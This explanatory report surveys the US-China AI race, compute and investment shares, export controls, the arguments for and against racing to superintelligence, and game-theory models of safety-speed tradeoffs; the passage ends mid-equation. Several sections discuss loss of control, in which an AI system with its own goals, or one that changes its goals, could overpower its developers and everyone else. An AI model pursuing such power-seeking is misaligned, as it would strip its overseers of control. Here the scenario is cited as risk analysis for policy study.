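# The AI race and the national strategies offered as alternatives to racing

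## The AI race and the countries outside the lead

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence, mainly between the United States and China and between a handful of companies in those two countries. In the strict sense, an AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up AI development because it fears that a rival will get there first. Analysts dispute whether the United States and China fit that description.

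Most governments host none of the leading developers, yet their citizens use the same systems and face the same risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how these governments have to write rules for models that foreign companies build, without the power to license or tax those companies. A minister choosing a strategy for such a country, or an analyst judging one, has plenty of proposals to consider, but many of them answer different questions.

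### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and summarise medical research. Because new releases keep changing which models are the most capable, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

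Arithmetic on that scale takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 AI chips, hardware worth $7 billion and a power demand equal to that of up to 250,000 households. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that deploying models also requires compute, so a country without its own depends on somebody else's even to run a model it already has.

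How a developer releases a model determines who can switch it off. In 2025 the most common arrangement was access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on servers they do not control. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 45 of 95 notable models in that class. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so that others can run it themselves. Some licences forbid commercial use, but nobody can recall a copy that a user has already downloaded.

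An export control is a government rule that forbids or licenses the sale of a technology, or access to it, abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on rented compute, described in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies the use of more than a small cluster (roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent), even if the chips never enter China. ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that Commerce will enforce it.

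Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It raises the stakes of the race because whoever builds it first might gain an irreversible advantage, and because humans might become unable to direct or stop it, which is known as loss of control. A government needs a view on superintelligence if it joins a campaign to halt its development, but not if it only wants cheap and reliable AI for its hospitals.

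"Middle power" is the least precise of these terms. It usually means a state or bloc, other than the United States and China, with substantial economic or diplomatic weight. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition, and writers on AI tend to limit the term to the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues do not require wealth. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models and what developers must demonstrate. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample.

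France and Canada are borderline cases. Their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put the training compute of both companies below California's threshold as of 30 July 2026. The threshold is a convenient cutoff, and one larger training run by Mistral would take France out of the category without giving the French government much more influence over the United States or China.

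### The security dilemma

Two states that want only to be safe can still end up in a race. Suppose one government buys a large cluster of AI chips and trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid, so that engineers can repair them. Its rival sees the cluster being built. The same kind of model can also find flaws to attack, and the rival can't tell from outside which purpose it serves, so it builds a bigger cluster. The first government takes this as proof of hostile intent, brings its next training run forward and cuts the time it had allowed for testing.

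International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when a step that one state takes for its own safety looks like a threat to its rival, and the rival responds. Both states end up less safe than when they began, even though neither has attacked anyone.

The dilemma is worst where outsiders cannot tell defence from attack, and with general-purpose models that is hard almost by definition. It also means that goodwill is not enough to end a race, because a government that would gladly slow down still has to guess what the other one is doing. In principle, a third country might help each side check on the other. But fear is only one possible motive for racing. Companies also chase revenue, and reassurance will not slow down a state that wants dominance for its own sake.

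### How few hold the lead

In the 500-system dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the US accounted for about 75% of total performance and China for 15%. Epoch AI noted that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had shrunk to marginal roles by May 2025. *Capability club*, an early-2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says the US and China together host around 90% of the world's capacity. That combined figure fairly describes everyone else's position, but it doesn't show how far the US is ahead of China.

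A newer estimate, which starts from customs records, appeared in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world shares the remaining 18% or so. The earlier figure of 15% for China came from adding up known supercomputers rather than following chip shipments, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that China's share fell.

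China's real share is uncertain. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025. Chips can also be used from another country. In ChinaTalk's model, remote access accounts for about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, which a count by location would credit to the host country.

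Companies hold the lead as much as countries do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A data centre in a middle power may therefore belong to an American company that has to obey American law.

Counts of models show a narrower gap between the two leaders and an equally wide one behind them. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI alone released 19. These numbers come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, so they are not a complete count, and a model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. The list also keeps growing. The Brookings Institution's *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) cites later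 totals for 2025 from South Korea's science ministry, which are 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea. The ratio between the United States and China is almost unchanged. A notable model is not necessarily a frontier model, and Brookings judges the Korean models to be below the best American and Chinese ones.

Private investment is the most lopsided measure. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, $12.4 billion into Chinese ones and $5.9 billion into British ones. All of Europe attracted $20.9 billion. The Chinese figure omits much state-directed money. Government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to earn returns and serve its priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, but the estimate has no yearly breakdown, so it cannot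 simply be added to the 2025 figure. The American figure leaves out what established companies spend on their own data centres. Brookings expects capital spending by the five companies that own most of the compute to pass $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

These shares don't measure capability. American companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, yet in March 2026 the top American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in the performance rankings that Stanford HAI follows. One ranking in one month is weak evidence, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, a middle power's models won't necessarily lag as far behind American ones as its spending does.

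Several countries with almost no frontier models of their own supply hardware that the leaders cannot easily do without. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. American industry also relies on Europe, Japan and South Korea for chipmaking machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

### Protecting a country and changing the race

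Strategies for countries outside the lead have two aims, which their advocates often fail to distinguish. One is to protect the country from the race, so that its ministries, banks and factories keep working whoever wins and whatever a foreign government decides about access. The danger of losing access became real in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. The other aim is to change the race itself, which can mean changing its speed, its safety (how much testing developers do and how much risk they accept) or its outcome (who ends up with the most capable systems and on what terms everyone else may use them).

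Brookings argues that middle powers need enough capacity, portability (the ability to move work from one supplier to another), choice and bargaining power "to prevent dependence from becoming subordination." A country could fully achieve this protective aim without making the race any slower or less dangerous.

The two aims require different evidence of success. A government can rehearse the loss of a supplier to see whether its essential services keep running. To show that it has changed the race, it needs evidence that a rehearsal can't provide, namely that a leading developer or state acted differently as a result of what the government did.

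The aims can also conflict. ECFR's commentary begins with guaranteed access to frontier models, a form of protection. It then proposes that the EU and economies such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan pool their resources and challenge the dominance of American and Chinese laboratories. If such a club fell short of the frontier, its members might still gain some independence. If it reached the frontier, it would become a third contestant in the race and give both leaders another rival to fear. Conversely, a country that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence gains no protection while it waits, and it may annoy the supplier it depends on.

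Much of what governments build is meant for protection. It is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI models and compute that a state owns or can keep running without another state's permission. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), classes 59% of the government projects it tracks as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. These figures are counts of projects, so a small computing centre counts as much as a vast one.

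A government outside the lead has five broad options:

- It can deal for access to frontier models and chips, either by aligning with one leading power or by hedging, which means keeping working ties with both so that it does not depend on one.
- It can use its control of a chokepoint, a stage of the AI supply chain that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace.
- It can build models and compute of its own, alone or with partners.
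- It can join a coalition that seeks a moratorium on superintelligence, an agreed halt to its development, or that tries to deter others from building it.
- It can work for common rules, testing and declarations, along with verification, the means by which the parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

National models and deals for access mainly protect the country that pursues them. A moratorium or common rules are mainly attempts to change the race itself, and control of a chokepoint can serve either aim, depending on what the government asks for in return. Few countries rely on only one option. South Korea subsidises national models, is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory and has signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Its models could fail while its memory chips gave it influence, or the reverse, so anyone judging its policy has to assess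 each part separately.

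## Whether the United States and China are racing

A country that hopes to slow the United States and China by reassuring them needs to know whether fear of each other drives them. Officials in both countries talk openly about competition, but that doesn't settle the question. Better evidence comes from the two governments' stated goals, what they fund and forbid, and how they respond to proposals for restraint.

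### Stated aims

The plainest American call for a race came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission cannot fund such a programme itself. AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after it. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) noted in *The Manhattan Trap* that such calls had so far had little influence on American military or industrial policy. They wrote that the dominant view in Washington favoured keeping a general technological lead over China, which the country could do without racing to superintelligence.

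The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits that older view, even though its title is *Winning the Race*. In the introduction, the White House says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan's measures cover permits for data centres, lighter regulation, exports of American technology to allies and research on reliability, and none of them sets a date or a budget for AGI.

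Donald Trump's version, from September 2026, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this as a sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, but it is weaker evidence of a policy than of a narrative. Trump's administration also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an American official who speaks of leading in super intelligence may mean only chatbots, chips and data centres.

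China's best-known statement of its AI ambitions is a plan published in July 2017 by the State Council, the country's cabinet. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan. A foreign reader could fairly take the 2030 goal as an intention to overtake the United States, but the plan does not set a goal of reaching superintelligence.

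Current policy puts even more weight on use. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with adoption targets for AI devices and agents of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An industry ministry official put the AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion) and said that more than 30% of large manufacturers were using AI, according to *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber. If the ministry measures the industry as the 2017 planners did, China has already passed its 2030 target for the industry's size. The official also promised support for advanced chips, algorithms and brain-inspired AI. Beijing is therefore funding frontier research, but these policies treat it as one part of an industrial programme.

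The best Chinese evidence for a race to superintelligence is a September 2025 speech by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. Wu presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence in which AI first learns from humans, then acts for them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He also said that Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan it had already committed to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The speech shows that at least one Chinese company is aiming for superintelligence. It doesn't show that the Chinese state is, just as the similar ambitions of American companies don't make superintelligence the aim of the US government.

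Neither country has an agreed definition of winning. The commission wanted the United States to acquire AGI, while the White House wanted it to have the largest AI ecosystem. Chinese planners have measured success by research standing, industrial output and adoption. If the United States had the best model in 2030 and China had the most factories using AI, both governments could declare victory. Such a contest also has no point at which either side could safely stop. Superintelligence might end it, but only if one country reached it in a leap too fast for the other to catch up.

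### Money and controls

Spending shows how fast the two countries are moving but is poor evidence of why. Most of the American money comes from companies and investors who expect a return, and a company builds much the same data centre whether it aims to win customers or to serve national security. Chinese state funds also have ordinary industrial goals.

Trade controls are more revealing because the government that imposes them gives up sales to hold a rival back. The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, citing national security, and has since widened the rules. The rule of 16 November 2026 on rented compute extends them to third countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Gulf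 News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* mentions reports that the latest restrictions have already slowed work on some Chinese models.

Yet the United States still sells China some powerful chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said in November that Chinese buyers could obtain licences for the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Trump suggested that the newer Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A president convinced that the first superintelligence would settle the balance of power would be unlikely to sell a rival the means to build it, so Trump may instead want American companies to earn money while they stay a generation ahead.

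Chinese behaviour is just as mixed. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and concluded that China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. He has an interest in describing American policy as a success, but Chinese companies have partly confirmed his account. Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese laboratories would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, and Wu said that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on its own chips. If Beijing cared most about reaching superintelligence first, it would probably want its companies to buy every H200 on offer. Building a domestic chip industry slows AI development now but makes China less dependent on the United States later. Chinese developers still want the best American hardware, however. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing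 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

### Responses to proposals for restraint

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that one purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

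The dialogue took shape in September 2026, although the two sides count its meetings differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place during that month's trade talks. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called the meeting planned for November the "next round". Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* relays the American account, in which the November meeting was to be the first of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

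The American and Chinese plans for November overlapped in substance. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary channel linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on people close to the Chinese negotiators. It says the negotiators wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. They also wanted more countries to have a voice. Neither side's plans included a limit on how fast or how far the two countries develop AI.

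As of 4 December, there was no confirmation that the exchange had taken place. A report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave its date as 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, described it as due that month. The dialogue's confirmed results are therefore one session inside the trade talks and an agreement to set up an incident channel.

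Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also records him saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the summit contains the military agreement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

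Slowing development would be a bigger concession for each side than a hotline, and the available evidence on it comes from people outside government. On 30 November the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, published essays calling for more caution in developing advanced AI. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports, modelled on civil aviation.

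These experts don't speak for the Chinese government, but their reasoning is informative. Gao put development first, which a Chinese adviser might do even if the United States had no AI industry. Reassurance from Washington would not address that reasoning. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an American offer of a mutual slowdown that both sides could check, because Washington has not made one.

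The evidence points to a hard technological competition between the United States and China, with some features of a race. The United States tries to slow China down and cites Chinese progress as a reason to keep its own companies moving, and China responds by speeding up its chip industry. The evidence does not establish that the two governments are racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues agree, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That judgement could go out of date quickly, since Alibaba already aims to build superintelligence and the Chinese state could adopt the same goal without announcing it. For now, a middle power goes beyond the evidence if it assumes either that Beijing would refuse any agreement or that it would welcome a halt.

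### The case for racing

Even if no such race exists today, some Americans argue that their country should start one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into one or less. He writes that the resulting superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Since he thinks China will build or steal such a system if it can, he wants the United States and its allies to have it first. In 2024 Amodei also argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to secure military superiority.

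The argument for racing depends on winning being much better than coming second, and on a rival that would go ahead even if the United States held back. If both premises are true, American restraint would not prevent superintelligence and would only change who controls it. The argument can hold even if China is not racing now, as long as China could start later and catch up while the United States waited.

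Aschenbrenner also responds to the charge that racing is reckless. He agrees that a close race would be dangerous, because neither side could risk pausing when its systems began to behave strangely. But he argues that a lead of a year or two would give the front-runner time to work on safety. It could also use its lead to offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

A lead allows time for safety only if it is large and the leader is willing to give some of it up. In the rankings that Stanford follows, the American lead was slim in March 2026. American developers also compete with one another, so a company that paused for safety might lose its customers to another American company long before China caught up. The government could order all of them to pause, but Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American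 leadership.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the racing argument but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, because a decisive advantage over China would have to include the ability to defeat its nuclear deterrent. China would have a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps in a limited strike that it hoped would not escalate.

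The United States could avoid that danger if China did not understand what was at stake, but this contradicts the premise that states are well informed. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project of the required scale would be almost impossible to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States could not count on winning.

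Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. The first is that developers could lose control of the system. The advantage is decisive only if capabilities rise too fast for other states to catch up, and developers are most likely to lose control during such a rise. The second is that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. A hurried and secret project to help a democracy build the system first could therefore destroy that democracy.

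They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather see both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. Inspection could then be enough to prevent a race. They expect inspection to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. This is the weakest step in the argument, because companies now train their most capable models as commercial products, and the next one might be dangerous. If inspectors could not tell a dangerous project from a civilian one, the security dilemma would return.

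An advocate of racing can also avoid this problem by making the weaker claim that superintelligence would bring a large but not decisive military advantage. China would then have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to hurry, since it could recover from developing superintelligence second.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum weigh the risks and benefits of racing without granting those premises. They think advocates understate the risks, which include nuclear instability and less effective safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, partly because spies might steal whatever gave it the lead. They think international cooperation, perhaps with some form of deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. The best reply is that cooperation helps only to the extent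 that the other side complies, and that a country that slows down first may have less to bargain with. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but not against opening talks while development continues, as the two governments have begun to do.

The same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall have since grouped the dangers of racing into three kinds: the United States might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI they build. At most one side can win the race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

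In their account, war could start without anyone reaching superintelligence. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis over Taiwan, each believing it would win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its military networks. Fear of falling behind could also tempt a weaker state to hand nuclear decisions to machines.

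Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why a country might not attack its rival. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction and feel no urge to attack. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which makes each very reluctant to strike the other's data centres. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligent opponent. If Fearon is right, war is less likely, but the advantage that was supposed to justify the race is also smaller.

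Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a new danger, because an AI system with its own goals could defeat the winner of the race along with everybody else. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. Expert guesses about a technology that does not yet exist deserve limited weight, but they are enough to justify planning for the risk. An advocate of racing can reply that American restraint would leave the riskiest work to less careful developers abroad. The strength of that reply depends on how careful Chinese developers would be, and the experts in Hong Kong opposed a slowdown but favoured safety standards and cooperation with the United States. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with others. Its own safety research would be useful even if China never reciprocated.

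### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of racing is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. When one government announces a race, others have to consider that it is serious. They spend more, share less and start to see safety rules as a handicap. The first government then cites their response as proof that it was right.

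Something similar may be happening with chips. American controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own, and each Chinese advance gives Washington a reason to tighten the controls. But Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips years before the 2022 controls, so race talk was not the only cause.

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 allows a better test, because historians now know what Americans believed and what was true. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made the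 gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, photographs from the Corona spy satellites helped analysts cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, though the true number was about four.

By then the belief had shaped policy. President Eisenhower had expanded the missile programmes and agreed to station shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Kennedy accelerated the Minuteman missile and Polaris submarine programmes in early 1961 and kept building after the estimate fell. The Minuteman force eventually reached 1,000 missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union then built until it overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. In 1967 Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted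 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

The episode supports the main claim of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, since a false belief about a rival contributed to a real build-up, which the rival then matched. It doesn't show that words alone can cause a build-up, because the Soviet Union was a hostile nuclear power with a working missile, its leader was bluffing, and the American armed forces wanted new weapons anyway.

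Some facts about Chinese AI are easier to check than facts about Soviet missiles were in 1958. Anyone can test a Chinese model once it is released, so a politician who invents a capability gap risks quick correction. Unreleased models and governments' intentions are much harder to observe. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, so a mistaken belief that China is racing to superintelligence could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

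## Why rival states accept more risk when they race

A government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is in a race has a reason to test its AI systems less thoroughly than it would without a rival. Testing takes time, and the rival can use that time to catch up. The government may know that haste endangers its own population and still judge that waiting would be worse. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when that judgement is sound and what would have to change to make it unsound.

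### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work starts from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if s is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster.

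A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it: the chance that the leader's AI works, times the value of losing to a successful rival. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning at that level of safety is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking therefore pays as long as

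s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader stays ahead only if its safety is no higher than its lead (Δ) divided by the enmity (e). Lowering safety further would add risk without any benefit, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same formula when it restates the model.

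A lead of 0.3 means the leader could take that much more care than its rival and still tie. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The risk falls, even though neither side is more skilled or conscientious, because defeat is less bad for the follower. The follower then has less reason to gamble, so the leader can take more care.

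Two teams might reach the first of these results as follows. Both begin with full precautions, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The follower cuts its safety to 0.69 and moves narrowly in front. The leader cuts to 0.98 and retakes first place. They continue in this way, each cut a reasonable reply to the one before, until the follower has no precautions left and the leader's safety has fallen to 0.3.

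In this model, Leopold Aschenbrenner is right to hope that a large American lead would leave time for safety, and reassuring rivals would also help. But widening the lead can increase enmity. If an export control widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and the resentment it caused raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. An agreement to share the winnings would lower enmity. In the version by Bova and colleagues, requiring the winner to give half of its prize to causes that every team fully valued would halve the effective enmity, provided the losers believed the winner would do so.

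Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67% with two fully informed teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams then make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

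The model's most surprising result is that disaster is always least likely when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more, the risk is zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety, and it adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A fully informed team that is behind knows exactly how much safety it has to cut to overtake. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, the risk can be higher if teams know only their own capability than if they know both.

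The missile gap, which seems to clash with this result, differs from the model because American analysts believed in a Soviet lead that did not exist. Better information about Soviet forces would have corrected that mistake and saved the United States a build-up. The uninformed teams in the model have no such false belief, since each knows that it could be anywhere in the field and gives itself an average chance. The result also does not count against inspection, because it concerns information about how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping a promise. An inspector who reported compliance without revealing capability would avoid the problem, though that may be hard to arrange.

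Two features of the model limit how well it applies to superpowers. First, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin, so two exactly equal teams with even the slightest enmity keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until none remain. Real races involve luck, and tiny differences rarely decide them. Second, the model uses enmity to represent both how much a team minds losing and how much it fears a disaster. A government that dreads human extinction far more than a rival's supremacy therefore has low enmity in the model, as does a government that hardly minds coming second.

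### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the fear of defeat and the fear of catastrophe separate variables. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It models two states, a front-runner and a laggard, and each of them either races to superintelligence or pauses. The outcome depends on four variables:

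- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead over the laggard, which combines computing power, research progress and the size of the economy.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win the race than to come second. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is the harm that each state suffers if humans lose control, measured in multiples of the prize for winning safely.
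- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far the better-placed state can count on winning.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. The winner's advantage, W, is only what a state loses by coming second. Because C can be greater than 1, catastrophe can be far worse than defeat even when the winner takes all (W = 1).

Roussel and colleagues assign a safety level of 1 to a state that pauses and 0.85 to a state that races, so there is a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. They base this figure on surveys. Median forecasts of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The 15% isn't calculated from those answers and is best read as a reasonable guess. Assuming that a pause carries no risk is also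 optimistic, since a system that developers finish slowly could still go wrong.

In the model, "pause" means a moratorium that ends once superintelligence is safe. Two states that pause take as long as safety requires, and one of them eventually wins without a catastrophe.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A simplified example uses the payoffs of Roussel and colleagues but rounder probabilities. Two states are equally capable. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a state that races alone is certain to win.

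Take a winner's advantage of 1. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a prize worth 1 and otherwise gets nothing, so the expected value is 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone beats a mutual pause while

0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5,

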